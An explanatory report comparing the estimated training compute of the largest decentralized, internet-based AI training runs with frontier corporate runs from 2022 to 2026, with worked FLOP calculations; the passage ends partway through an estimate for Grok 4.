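# How the Compute of Decentralized AI Training Runs Compares with Frontier Runs, 2022 to 2026

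## What counts as a decentralized run, and how is training compute measured?

Decentralized training means training one AI model on computers that are in different places, usually belong to different owners, and exchange data over the ordinary internet. The leading AI companies instead train their language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, on tens of thousands of specialized chips in purpose-built data centers. A few startups, including Prime Intellect, Nous Research, Pluralis Research and Covenant AI, are trying to train models without such data centers by pooling scattered hardware.

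Whether decentralized runs can keep up with frontier runs matters to governments as well as to the startups. Epoch AI (2025) pointed out in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* that many proposals for regulating AI depend on internet training staying far behind, because officials can track a few very large data centers much more easily than thousands of small ones. Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that collects data on AI development and supplies most of the public estimates for the largest corporate runs.

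Researchers largely agree on the unit for measuring training compute, but not on which runs count as decentralized.

### Counting operations

A language model consists mostly of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, software feeds the model text in batches and adjusts the parameters after each one to make the model better at predicting what comes next. Developers count the text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. They count the computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures speed. Training compute is the total number of operations in a run, so a small group of machines working for a year can match a large one working for a week.

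For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The six is the number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. In the forward pass, the model multiplies each parameter by an incoming value and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations. In the backward pass, the software works out how each parameter contributed to the error. This takes about twice as many operations, four, because the software must calculate the effect of both the parameters and the signals that pass between layers. If a developer trains on the same text more than once, its tokens count toward D each time.

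INTELLECT-1, a model that Prime Intellect finished in November 2024, makes an easy example. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, give it 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens:

6 × 10 billion × 1 trillion = 6 × 10²² FLOP

or 6e22 in the usual shorthand. Epoch AI arrives at the same figure.

The formula needs one adjustment for mixture-of-experts models. These contain many sub-networks ("experts") and send each token through only a few of them, so N should be the number of active parameters. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth has 2 trillion parameters, of which 288 billion are active, and was trained on more than 30 trillion tokens, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* The active count gives about 5e25 FLOP, while the full count gives 3.6e26, about seven times as high (calculated from those figures). INTELLECT-1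 and the two larger decentralized models, Nous Research's Consilience and Covenant AI's Covenant-72B, are all dense, meaning that every parameter is used for every token. Using total parameters would therefore overstate compute only for the corporate models, and so exaggerate their lead over the decentralized ones.

Companies often keep N and D secret. An outsider can then estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, each chip's peak speed, and the share of that peak the run achieved. Meta documented Llama 2 70B unusually well, so both calculations are possible, and Epoch AI's *Records*, the guide to the fields of its model database, compares them. About 1.72 million chip-hours at 40% of a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s come to 7.7e23 FLOP. The formula, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, gives 8.4e23. The two estimates differ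 by about 9%, far less than the gaps between decentralized and frontier runs.

The hardware method is easy to misapply because "utilization" has two meanings. In the calculation above, it means the share of theoretical peak speed that the hardware reaches, typically 30% to 50%. Jaghouar and colleagues report 36–41% for INTELLECT-1 by this measure, but they also report a "compute utilization" of 83–96%, which is the share of time that machines were training and not waiting for one another. Using the higher figure in the calculation would more than double the compute estimate.

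### Why the links matter

In ordinary training, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work through their own portion of a batch of text. Each group computes a gradient, a list of small corrections to all the parameters, and the groups must average their gradients before any of them can take the next step. This sends a message about as large as the model across the network at every step. Links inside a data center can carry up to 3.2 terabits per second, compared with 0.5 to 4 gigabits per second for the machines of INTELLECT-1. Epoch AI considered a worse case, in which a model with the 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek-V3 is trained over home connections that upload 60 megabits per second. Each update would take about eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years. DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), a method from Google DeepMind, avoids communicating at every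 step by having each group, or worker, take several hundred steps alone. The workers then average the changes in their parameters, apply the result to a shared model and start again from there. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) found that eight workers could communicate 500 times less and still match fully synchronized training, on a model of 150 million parameters. Prime Intellect used a more cautious version for INTELLECT-1, with an exchange every 100 steps, or about every 38 minutes. The method loses some efficiency as the number of workers grows.

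### Which runs belong on which side

"Decentralized" has at least two meanings in this literature. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses it for any training that draws on scattered resources. The paper divides the field into a "community-driven" branch, where independent parties pool machines, and an "organizational" one, where a rich organization combines several of its own clusters or data centers. It cites Meta's Llama 3, among other references, for the organizational branch. Epoch AI has also used the word for a single company's run across many sites.

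Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, argue that policy discussions often conflate distributed and decentralized training. They would reserve "distributed" for a run that a central entity coordinates across distant sites, and "decentralised" for a run on community compute without such a coordinator. Their chart lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as distributed and INTELLECT-1 as decentralized. The distinction is right, but the absence of a coordinator is a hard test to apply. Prime Intellect decided who could join INTELLECT-1, and Kryś and colleagues say that no training protocol had yet become fully decentralized.

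The type of link is easier to check. This report counts a run as decentralized if its sites, which usually have several owners, exchanged updates over the ordinary internet. A run that one company spreads across its own sites, linked by dedicated fiber, is a multi-data-center run and is grouped with frontier runs, however far apart the sites are. The typical participant in a decentralized run, called a peer, is a server with eight data-center GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, rather than a home computer. In the Covenant-72B run, each peer needed at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*).

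The two kinds of link differ so much in bandwidth that they lead to different engineering. Epoch AI calculates that a business internet line of 10 gigabits per second could send the gradients of a 560-million-parameter model in just under a second. For a hypothetical ten-gigawatt run across 23 sites, the same analysis assumes fiber carrying 6 petabits per second between neighboring sites, which is 600,000 times as much. A company with links of that kind can train in the ordinary synchronized way. Google did so for Gemini Ultra because its network between data centers was fast enough, according to the model's technical report, *Gemini* (2023). It did so again for Gemini 2.5, using several pods of 8,960 chips each in multiple data centers, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025). *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) puts the useful share of that run's throughput at 93%,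 so spreading it across data centers can have slowed it only slightly.

OpenAI had a similar reason to train across several clusters. Amin Tootoonchian, its chief system architect, said that GPT-4.5 needed more compute than one cluster could provide, so "we had to go to multicluster training" (transcript in *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model). Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* lists Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 as models "known to have been trained across multiple clusters".

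The rule about links affects the result far more than any other choice of definition. Without it, every multi-site run would count as decentralized, and the frontier companies would appear on both sides of the comparison. Epoch AI guesses that Gemini 2.5 took between 5e25 and 5e26 FLOP, while the largest training run it knows of, xAI's Grok 4, took about 5e26. The largest "decentralized" run of 2025 would then have used between a tenth and all of the compute of the largest frontier run. For internet runs, by contrast, Epoch AI put the difference at about a thousandfold in December 2025.

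### Three more counting rules

Pretraining, the long first phase on general text, is listed separately from later tuning, called fine-tuning or post-training. For most decentralized models, tuning adds little compute. Covenant-72B, for example, saw about 1.1 trillion tokens in pretraining and 14.8 billion in fine-tuning, a little over 1% more. Tuning matters more when a project starts from somebody else's model. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes how Prime Intellect improved an existing 32-billion-parameter model across a global network by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training reinforces the behavior that led to better attempts. Only that second stage was decentralized. However, Epoch AI's *Estimation* includes the pretraining of any base model in a model's training compute and lists fine-tuning in a separate column. Using that total would credit the volunteers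 with pretraining that another company did in the usual, centralized way.

Reinforcement learning also makes the formula harder to apply. Much of the compute goes into generating attempts, many of which the training software discards. In INTELLECT-2, the machines that generated attempts used four times the compute of the machines that trained on them. The phases are even harder to separate in corporate runs because companies seldom publish the split. Some frontier totals may therefore include tuning that the decentralized figures leave out, which would make the gap look somewhat larger than it is. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* that "training compute" is hard to define, for instance when a larger model has written part of the training data.

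This report counts only compute that a project has already spent, because plans far exceed results and participation is hard to predict when peers can leave at will. Kryś and colleagues recorded in 2025 that startups in the field hoped to train models on the level of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, by the end of that year. At that point, their largest pretraining runs were still about a thousand times smaller than the frontier's. The Covenant-72B team had to extend its training schedule because fewer peers than expected took part. Lidin and colleagues describe Consilience, a model with 40 billion parameters, as ongoing and list 1.2 trillion tokens for its first run. The calculation uses only those tokens and excludes any that Nous Research may add later.

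This report assigns each decentralized run to the year in which it finished. INTELLECT-1, which trained from October 10 to November 22, 2024, counts for 2024. The date matters because frontier compute has been growing about fivefold a year, so comparing a run with the frontier of six months later multiplies the gap by about 2.2 (the square root of five). Companies usually keep the end of training secret, so for their models the report uses the release date instead. A frontier model that finished training in autumn and came out in spring is therefore counted a year late, and outsiders can't fully correct for that.

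### The gap as a number

With these rules the gap is a plain ratio:

gap = training compute of the year's largest frontier run ÷ training compute of the year's largest decentralized run

Because the ratios are so large, it helps to give them in orders of magnitude (powers of ten) as well. A gap of 10 is one order of magnitude, 300 is about two and a half, and 1,000 is three. An error in either compute estimate changes the ratio by the same factor. If the estimate for the frontier run could be ten times too high or too low, a gap of 1,000 could be anything from 100 to 10,000, even when the decentralized figure is exact.

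The confidence labels in Epoch AI's database show that errors of that size are realistic. With 90% probability, a "confident" figure should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. INTELLECT-1 meets the standard for "confident" because its developers published its parameter and token counts. Epoch AI's example of a "speculative" figure is GPT-4, because the estimate relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run.

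### How Epoch AI compiles its data

The database holds 3,731 models, of which 1,429 (38%) have a figure for training compute. Staff find models through literature reviews, conference papers, older datasets, news coverage and announcements from the main laboratories. To be included, a model must be reliably documented and must have been trained. It is labeled "notable" if, for example, it has more than 5,000 citations or a million monthly users, led its field on a recognized benchmark, or cost more to train than $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater.

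When developers publish their training compute, Epoch AI uses their figure. Otherwise it prefers to count operations, as in the formula above, and estimates from hardware when details of the model are missing. If neither method is possible, it can estimate compute from benchmark scores, using curves fitted to models for which both are known. This last method is the weakest, because it would overestimate the compute used by a developer that had found a more efficient way to train.

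The database also has a "frontier" label, which Epoch AI defines in one place as the top five models by training compute at the time of release, and in its *Overview* as the top ten. The gap, however, uses only the largest run of each year.

The general database covers prominent models better than less prominent ones. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, prominent releases usually enter within days, while others can take months. Decentralized models are mostly small and little cited, so the database is not a reliable source for a complete list of them. For its December 2025 article, Epoch AI therefore reviewed more than 100 papers on decentralized training and published an annotated database of them. Because that database lists papers rather than runs, it could still miss a project that trained a model without writing it up.

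## How much compute did the largest decentralized runs use?

The largest decentralized run known to have finished by early December 2026, Covenant-72B, used about 4.8e23 FLOP. That is about 3,700 times the compute of GPT-JT, the largest known run from 2022. The record rose almost 500-fold between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, but only about eightfold after that.

Few projects publish a FLOP figure, so most of these totals come from the formula 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. D is usually the less certain input. Developers put the parameter count in a model's name, but some never say how many tokens they trained it on. This matters a good deal in 2026 because the largest decentralized models by parameter count had very little training.

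### 2022 and 2023: fine-tuning and experiments

The startup Together AI released GPT-JT on November 29, 2022. It had not trained the model from scratch. It took GPT-J-6B, an existing open model with 6 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on another 3.53 billion tokens. According to Together AI's *Releasing GPT-JT powered by open-source AI* (2022), the machines exchanged data at 1 gigabit per second, compared with 100 gigabits to 1.6 terabits in a typical data center. The fine-tuning comes to

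6 × 6 billion × 3.53 billion ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP

GPT-JT holds a modest record for decentralized training compute, excluding the pretraining of GPT-J. Its training took a few weeks at most.

There is no well-documented case of a larger model being trained from scratch over the internet in 2022, but Epoch AI's estimates allow a rough check. Epoch estimates that the compute used by the largest decentralized runs grew about 600,000-fold between 2020 and late 2025, or about 20-fold a year. Its highest figure for 2025 is 6e23 FLOP, which implies roughly 1e18 in 2020. Two years of 20-fold growth from there gives 4e20, about three times the figure for GPT-JT. GPT-JT is therefore about the right size for a 2022 record, though a somewhat larger run could have gone unnoticed.

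In 2023 researchers published methods that later runs depended on, but this work produced no large model. SWARM, which Epoch AI credits to Ryabinin and colleagues, is a form of pipeline parallelism, in which each machine holds only some of the model's layers and passes its output to a machine that holds the next layers. Smaller GPUs can therefore take part. CocktailSGD combined two ways of shrinking the messages between machines, and its developers tested it by fine-tuning models of up to 20 billion parameters. DiLoCo's main experiments used a far smaller model.

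CocktailSGD probably came closest to a record in 2023. Fine-tuning a 20-billion-parameter model on as many tokens as GPT-JT was trained on would have used about 4e20 FLOP, but this figure is only illustrative because the token count is assumed. Matching the 2024 record would have taken 500 billion tokens, far more than a fine-tuning experiment normally uses. The table at the end of this section therefore gives no record for 2023.

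### 2024: INTELLECT-1

Two projects trained models with roughly 10 billion parameters or more over the internet in 2024. Nous Research's *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA* says the company trained a 15-billion-parameter language model in a public test of DisTrO, its method for compressing the data that machines exchange. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion parameters.

INTELLECT-1, the smaller model, holds the record for compute. It was trained on 1 trillion tokens, using 6e22 FLOP. The Nous model would have needed about 670 billion tokens to match that, which is unlikely for a run its developer called a test.

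INTELLECT-1 trained from October 10 to November 22 on up to 14 servers, with a total of 112 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Servers joined and left during the run, and the average number of GPUs must have been much lower. An H100 has a theoretical top speed of about 990 trillion FLOP/s, and Prime Intellect reported reaching 36–41% of it. At that rate, 40 to 45 GPUs, or the equivalent of five or six servers, would have produced the run's 6e22 FLOP by running for the full 43 days.

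Most decentralized training projects, including INTELLECT-1, advertise either the maximum or the cumulative number of participants. Multiplying that number by the length of the run would overstate the compute.

### 2025: Consilience and its unfinished plan

Nous Research followed its 2024 test with the Psyche network, which coordinates training through a program on the Solana blockchain. The program keeps the list of participants and assigns their data. Training proceeds in blocks, which might be 500 steps long. New participants download the current model at the start of a block. If too many participants leave, training pauses until enough have joined.

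The first model on the network was Consilience, and the plan for it was ambitious. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* announced a dense model with 40 billion parameters and a training set of 20 trillion tokens, most of it web text, with about a trillion tokens of code. The full plan would have required

6 × 40 billion × 20 trillion = 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

or ten times as much as Covenant-72B used later. The actual run was far shorter. Lidin and colleagues, who compared their own model with Consilience, list 1.2 trillion tokens for its first run, 6% of the plan:

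6 × 40 billion × 1.2 trillion ≈ 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP

The dates on the model files fit a run of about three and a half months. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the Psyche Foundation last updated the untrained starting version on April 30, 2025 and the checkpoint that Lidin and colleagues tested on August 14. The Covenant-72B team still described the run as ongoing in 2026, but Nous Research had already turned to small experiments for choosing training data and to fine-tuning a 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes Consilience as an "initial training run" that had shown the network could work. The later models on the foundation's Hugging Face page have about 4 billion parameters.

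The figure of 2.9e23 FLOP for Consilience is less certain than the one for INTELLECT-1, because the token count of 1.2 trillion comes from another team. That count is consistent with Nous Research's description of Consilience as the largest distributed pretraining run by both parameters and data, which would mean it saw more than INTELLECT-1's 1 trillion tokens. However, Epoch AI says that INTELLECT-1, Consilience and an 8-billion-parameter model from Pluralis Research range from 6e22 to 6e23 FLOP. If the top of that range is Consilience, the model saw about 2.5 trillion tokens and used more compute than Covenant-72B.

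The range may be a rounded order of magnitude. This report uses the lower figure because its inputs can be traced, but the 2025 record could be too low by a factor of two.

Benchmark scores are not a reliable guide to how much compute a run used. Consilience did worse than INTELLECT-1 on all seven tests that Lidin and colleagues ran, despite using almost five times the compute. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam with four options per question, Consilience scored 24.2%, about what guessing would achieve, while INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%. Part of the reason may be that Nous Research planned to save a final phase of training on higher-quality text, which usually raises such scores, for a second version. Training also stopped very early relative to the plan.

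#### Pluralis Research

Unlike Nous Research and Prime Intellect, Pluralis Research used a method called Protocol Models. It splits a model's layers between machines, as SWARM does, and restricts the data passing between layers to a small set of directions, which makes the messages up to 100 times smaller. The company trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way, and a 7.5-billion-parameter model on a network of volunteers, according to Epoch AI.

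Neither is likely to hold the record for 2025. The bottom of Epoch AI's range, 6e22 FLOP, would correspond to training the 8-billion-parameter model on 1.25 trillion tokens. To pass Consilience, it would have needed 6 trillion tokens, five times as many as any other decentralized run in this comparison used.

#### Reinforcement learning at Prime Intellect

INTELLECT-2 used more machines than any of these runs. Over 800 nodes generated attempts at problems, and Epoch AI calls it the largest decentralized reinforcement learning run to date. But Alibaba had already trained the base model, QwQ-32B, centrally. Only the reinforcement learning was decentralized, so INTELLECT-2 does not belong in the series of pretraining records.

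GPT-JT is also a fine-tune, and it appears in the series only because 2022 has no better-documented run from scratch.

INTELLECT-3 does not count as decentralized, although its name might suggest otherwise. Prime Intellect again fine-tuned a model and applied reinforcement learning, this time on a larger scale, but it did so in a centralized setting.

### 2026: Covenant-72B

Covenant AI trained Covenant-72B on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own currency, TAO, for useful computing work. Bittensor is divided into "subnets", each devoted to one task, and the people who supply the computing are called miners. Covenant AI ran Subnet 3 under the name Templar and had already trained models of 1 to 8 billion parameters there.

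Lidin and colleagues describe a dense model with 72 billion parameters. It saw about 1.09 trillion tokens of web text, followed by a short final phase of 14.2 billion tokens of higher-quality material. The total is

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

or eight times the compute of INTELLECT-1 and about 1.65 times that of Consilience.

#### Who took part

Prime Intellect and Nous Research approved their participants in advance. Covenant AI let anyone join, so it needed a way to reject useless or dishonest work. Its system, Gauntlet, uses a validator, a participant that checks what the others submit. After each round of training, the validator measures how much each sampled participant's update improves the model's predictions on a small batch of text. It also checks whether the update helps more on the text assigned to that participant than on other text. If it doesn't, the participant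 has probably copied someone else's work or trained on the wrong data, and receives a negative score. The validator then selects the updates that go into the shared model.

The run used updates from at most 20 peers per round, and from 16.9 on average. Another 7.5 peers on average were active but did not have their updates selected, for a total of 24.4. Covenant AI kept these extra peers so that one could step in whenever a contributing peer dropped out. Each peer needed at least eight B200 GPUs, so the contributing peers had at least 135 GPUs on average, and all active peers had at least 195.

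Press accounts give other numbers. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, an AI research newsletter, counts about 20 peers, while BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) mentions more than 70 miners. Both figures have a basis in the technical report, according to which at least 70 different peers contributed at some point, but never more than 20 in the same round.

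BlockEden.xyz also writes that the miners used home internet connections. The technical report assumes a download speed of 500 megabits per second and an upload speed of 110, which a good home connection can provide. Participation was open in principle, but it required access to expensive data-center hardware. Renting a server with eight B200s costs about $50 an hour, according to *Orion-100B*, Cruz's account of a rival project.

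#### How reliable is the total?

Even the developers have only an estimate of the token count. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report from early in the run, explains that miners send back only their updates, and that a miner with faster hardware or better code can process more text than expected in the same time. The team therefore multiplied the number of active miners by the expected amount of text per miner and corrected for failed uploads. When it noticed that miners had become faster, it gave them less time for each round.

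The original target was at least 1.2 trillion tokens, and TAO Daily's *Templar (SN3) Completes Pre-Training of Covenant72B* reported that the run had processed roughly that many. The technical report gives about 1.1 trillion, and it is the better source because it came from the team itself and later than the target. Using 1.2 trillion tokens would raise the compute estimate by only 9%, to 5.2e23 FLOP.

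A larger uncertainty is whether the 1.1 trillion tokens include the work that the validator rejected. If they don't, and the peers whose updates were rejected worked at the same pace as the others, all the machines together did about 44% more computation, for a total of 6.9e23 FLOP. The extra work doesn't belong in the comparison because it did not train the model, but it does mean that the network was larger than the training compute suggests.

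The run's settings provide a check on its length. Each contributing peer trained on 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step and took 30 steps per round. An average of 16.9 peers therefore processed about 200 million tokens per round, so 1.1 trillion tokens required around 5,500 rounds. Each round took 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication, so the run would have lasted about 81 days without interruptions.

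The run actually took longer. Training began on September 12, 2025, and Epoch AI still described it as under way in an article dated December 29, 108 days later. Covenant AI had reported early trouble with validators that ran out of memory and peers that fell out of sync with the shared model, which could account for some of the delay. The company announced the finished model on March 10, 2026. Pretraining therefore probably ended in early 2026, so the run is counted under that year. If it ended in the last days of December, Covenant-72B would replace Consilience as the largest decentralized run of 2025, and 2026 would have no comparable run.

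### Did anyone finish a larger run in 2026?

At least three projects have reported decentralized training of models with more parameters than Covenant-72B, but none is known to have used nearly as much compute.

The best documented is Orion-100B, from the company Macrocosmos, which works on another Bittensor subnet. Cruz calls it the largest distributed pretraining run over the open internet. With 100 billion parameters, the model is indeed larger than Covenant-72B, but Macrocosmos stopped after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money:

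6 × 100 billion × 1.1 billion = 6.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP

This is about 1/720 of Covenant-72B's compute, and only five times GPT-JT's. Calculating from the hardware gives nearly the same total, 6.5e20 FLOP. The run used 48 Nvidia A100 GPUs for two days, each with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. The GPUs spent 81.8% of that time training, and reached 30.8% of their top speed while training.

Macrocosmos intended Orion-100B to show that single GPUs in five data centers, each holding a slice of the model, could train a model of this size at an acceptable speed. It did not present Orion-100B as a finished model. In June 2025 the company had opened a network to the public to train a 15-billion-parameter model, but the network failed almost immediately from overload and attacks. The company then spent months on more than 700 experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using almost 15 trillion tokens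 in all. Together, those experiments used roughly 1.3e23 FLOP, about 200 times the compute of Orion-100B. This does not count as a record because the total is spread over hundreds of separate models.

A second Bittensor project, Chutes, demonstrated decentralized training of a 176-billion-parameter model on four nodes connected over the internet, according to Victor in *Bittensor This Week*. To match Covenant-72B's compute, Chutes would have had to train the model on about 450 billion tokens. If each node had hardware similar to that of each of Covenant-72B's 17 peers, this would have taken about a year of continuous training, so a demonstration can't have come close to the same compute.

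The company 0G advertises DiLoCoX, a method that it associates with a 107-billion-parameter model. In its own comparison, 0G calls DiLoCoX a "general training framework" and Covenant-72B a "single model training run". The headline result for DiLoCoX is a throughput 357 times that of ordinary synchronized training, which can be measured without completing a run. The paper on the method dates from June 2025, so the result would not be from 2026 in any case.

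#### The trillion-parameter plan

The most ambitious plan of the year came from Subnet 3. On April 10, 2026, a month after announcing Covenant-72B, Covenant AI left Bittensor in a dispute over who controlled the network. Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves, known online as Const, continued the subnet's work under the new name Teutonic. TAO Daily's *teutonic is live* quotes a message in which Steeves promised a model with 1 trillion parameters, and BlockEden.xyz reported that the run would take place in mid-to-late May. Even if trained on no more text than Covenant-72B, a dense model of that size would have required 6.6e24 FLOP, 14 times the existing record.

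Subnet 3 released a much smaller model in August. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the page that accompanies the model, lists 8.6 billion parameters and says that the model is "marketed as 10B". The model came out of a competition that ran from June 2 to August 10. Miners took the current best model, trained it further on their own machines with whatever data they liked, and submitted the result. A submission became the new starting point if it predicted text better than the current best by a large enough margin. There were 2,163 of these contests and 203 changes of leader, and the final model was the 191st leader, from August 1.

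Whether this run counts as decentralized is debatable, because the miners took turns instead of training one model together by exchanging updates, and the losers' work contributed nothing to the final model. There is no published total for training tokens, since the organizers did not prescribe how long anyone should train. The four trillion tokens mentioned on the page are the pool from which the organizers drew test examples.

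A rough calculation suggests that Teutonic-I used less compute than the record set by Covenant-72B. With 8.6 billion parameters, Teutonic-I would have needed about 9 trillion training tokens to match that record. The successive leaders would have had to process those tokens in the 60 days to August 1, while the whole Covenant-72B network would have needed 81 days to do the same computation. A single miner with a very large cluster could in theory have worked that fast, but nothing indicates that one did.

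Teutonic-I nevertheless scored higher than Covenant-72B on most of the benchmarks that Dendrite Holdings reports, including 75.3% against 67.1% on MMLU. These scores are not good evidence that Teutonic-I used more compute, because better training data can also raise scores, and the developers do not say whether they checked the training data for test questions.

In August 2026, the developers of Teutonic-I compared it with INTELLECT-1, Consilience and Covenant-72B, along with two models from the Quasar family, whose architecture it shares. They had good reason to include the strongest decentralized models available, and Cruz also names the first three as the main earlier efforts. It is therefore unlikely that Nous Research, Pluralis Research or Prime Intellect had finished a larger run by then. There is also no sign that the trillion-parameter run has produced a model since. A run could still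 have ended in the autumn with little publicity, so the entry for 2026 is slightly less certain than the figures it is based on.

### The record for each year

The compute record for decentralized runs rose about 470-fold from GPT-JT to INTELLECT-1, then 4.8-fold to Consilience and 1.65-fold to Covenant-72B. The first increase is partly due to the shift from a short fine-tune to full pretraining. Covenant-72B may not have used more compute than Consilience if Epoch AI's upper figure for Consilience is correct.

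The table lists the largest known run of each year. The FLOP figures are 6 × parameters × tokens, calculated from the inputs shown.

| Year | Run | Parameters | Tokens | Peers and chips | Dates | Training compute (FLOP) | Source of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-JT (fine-tuning only) | 6 billion | 3.53 billion | GPUs on 1 Gbps links | Released Nov 29, 2022 | 1.3e20 | Together AI |
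| 2023 | No established record | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2024 | INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 servers (112 H100s) | Oct 10 – Nov 22, 2024 | 6e22 | Lidin and colleagues; Epoch AI |
| 2025 | Consilience (6% of planned tokens) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants | About Apr 30 – Aug 14, 2025 | 2.9e23 (possibly up to 6e23) | Lidin and colleagues |
| 2026 | Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Average of 16.9 contributing and 24.4 active peers, at least 8 B200s each | Sept 12, 2025 – early 2026 | 4.8e23 | Lidin and colleagues |

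## How much compute did the largest frontier runs use, and how well is that known?

xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, is the largest training run for which outsiders have a usable estimate. At about 5e26 FLOP, it took roughly 200 times as much compute as Google's PaLM, the largest run of 2022. The figure for PaLM should be accurate to within about 10%, because Google published the numbers that go into the formula. The one for Grok 4 could be wrong by a factor of two, and nobody outside the companies knows which run was the largest in 2026.

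Most developers disclose less than Google did for PaLM. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed were trained with at least 1e25 FLOP. It cited a total from the developer's own announcement for only one of them, Inflection-2. It gave no figure for eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI included those eight because of their performance and their developers' computing resources. It could not determine whether another 22 models had passed 1e25 FLOP.

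### 2022 and 2023: PaLM, GPT-4 and Gemini

Google's 2022 paper on PaLM gives 540 billion parameters and 780 billion training tokens. The model is dense, so the formula applies directly:

6 × 540 billion × 780 billion ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

OpenAI did not publish the number of chips or the length of the training run for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1e25 FLOP rests on those two figures. Leaked data point to around 25,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs running for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, which cites the research firm SemiAnalysis. At a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s each, those GPUs could have performed at most 6.1e25 to 6.7e25 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate is about a third of that maximum. Large runs usually reach 30% to 50%, which would put GPT-4 between 1.8e25 and 3.4e25 FLOP.

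That range is only as good as the leak, and Epoch AI labels its own estimate "low-precision".

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, seven months before its release, according to OpenAI's system card. If frontier runs were dated by the end of training instead of by release, GPT-4 would replace PaLM as the largest run of 2022 and raise that year's figure about eightfold.

Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra probably used more training compute than GPT-4. Epoch AI puts it at 5.0e25 FLOP, a "low-precision" estimate based on hardware details and benchmark scores. Google announced the model in December 2023 but did not open it to the public until February 2024. It is the largest run of 2023 if dated by its announcement, but if it is dated by its public release, GPT-4 is the largest run of 2023 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra counts as a 2024 run.

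### Estimating compute from test scores

When Epoch AI has to estimate a model's training compute from benchmark scores, it fits a separate S-shaped curve relating score to compute for each benchmark. It uses these curves to convert each of the model's scores into an amount of compute, then takes the median as its estimate. Because developers keep finding ways to get better scores from the same compute, Epoch AI fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

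Epoch AI checked the method by leaving out one model at a time and estimating its compute from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was 2.6e25 FLOP, compared with a true figure of 3.8e25. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2, an efficiently trained model, was 4.6e24 FLOP, more than four times the true figure of 1.0e24.

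Epoch AI does not use the method for reasoning models such as o1 and o3. These models do a lot of extra computation when they answer a question, which raises their scores without adding to their training compute.

### 2024: a disclosed figure and several close rivals

The 2024 figure is much easier to establish because Meta disclosed that it trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. That corresponds to a total of 3.8e25 FLOP.

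Llama may not have been the year's largest run, however. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4o also used 3.8e25 FLOP, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Chinese model GLM-4-Plus each used 3.6e25. All three estimates come from benchmark scores, so any of these models could easily have used twice as much compute as Llama, or half as much. There is also evidence from Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, who said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train and that its training had not involved a larger or more expensive model.

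If the estimates are taken at face value, the largest run of 2024 used about a quarter less compute than Gemini 1.0 Ultra had the year before. The estimate for Gemini is too uncertain to show a real decline, but nothing suggests that frontier compute grew much in 2024.

### 2025: how to estimate Grok 4

xAI then raised the record about tenfold. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, released in February 2025, took 4.6e26 FLOP, and Epoch AI puts Grok 4 at about 5e26.

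xAI has not published a total for Grok 4. The estimate rests largely on the company's public statements, which Epoch AI describes as "often vague". A rough reconstruction, using assumptions about the length and speed of the run, shows which parts are solid.

The calculation begins with Grok 3, which xAI trained on about 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Suppose pretraining lasted three months and the chips averaged 40% of their top speed of 990 trillion FLOP/s:

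100,000 × 990 trillion FLOP/s × 40% × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

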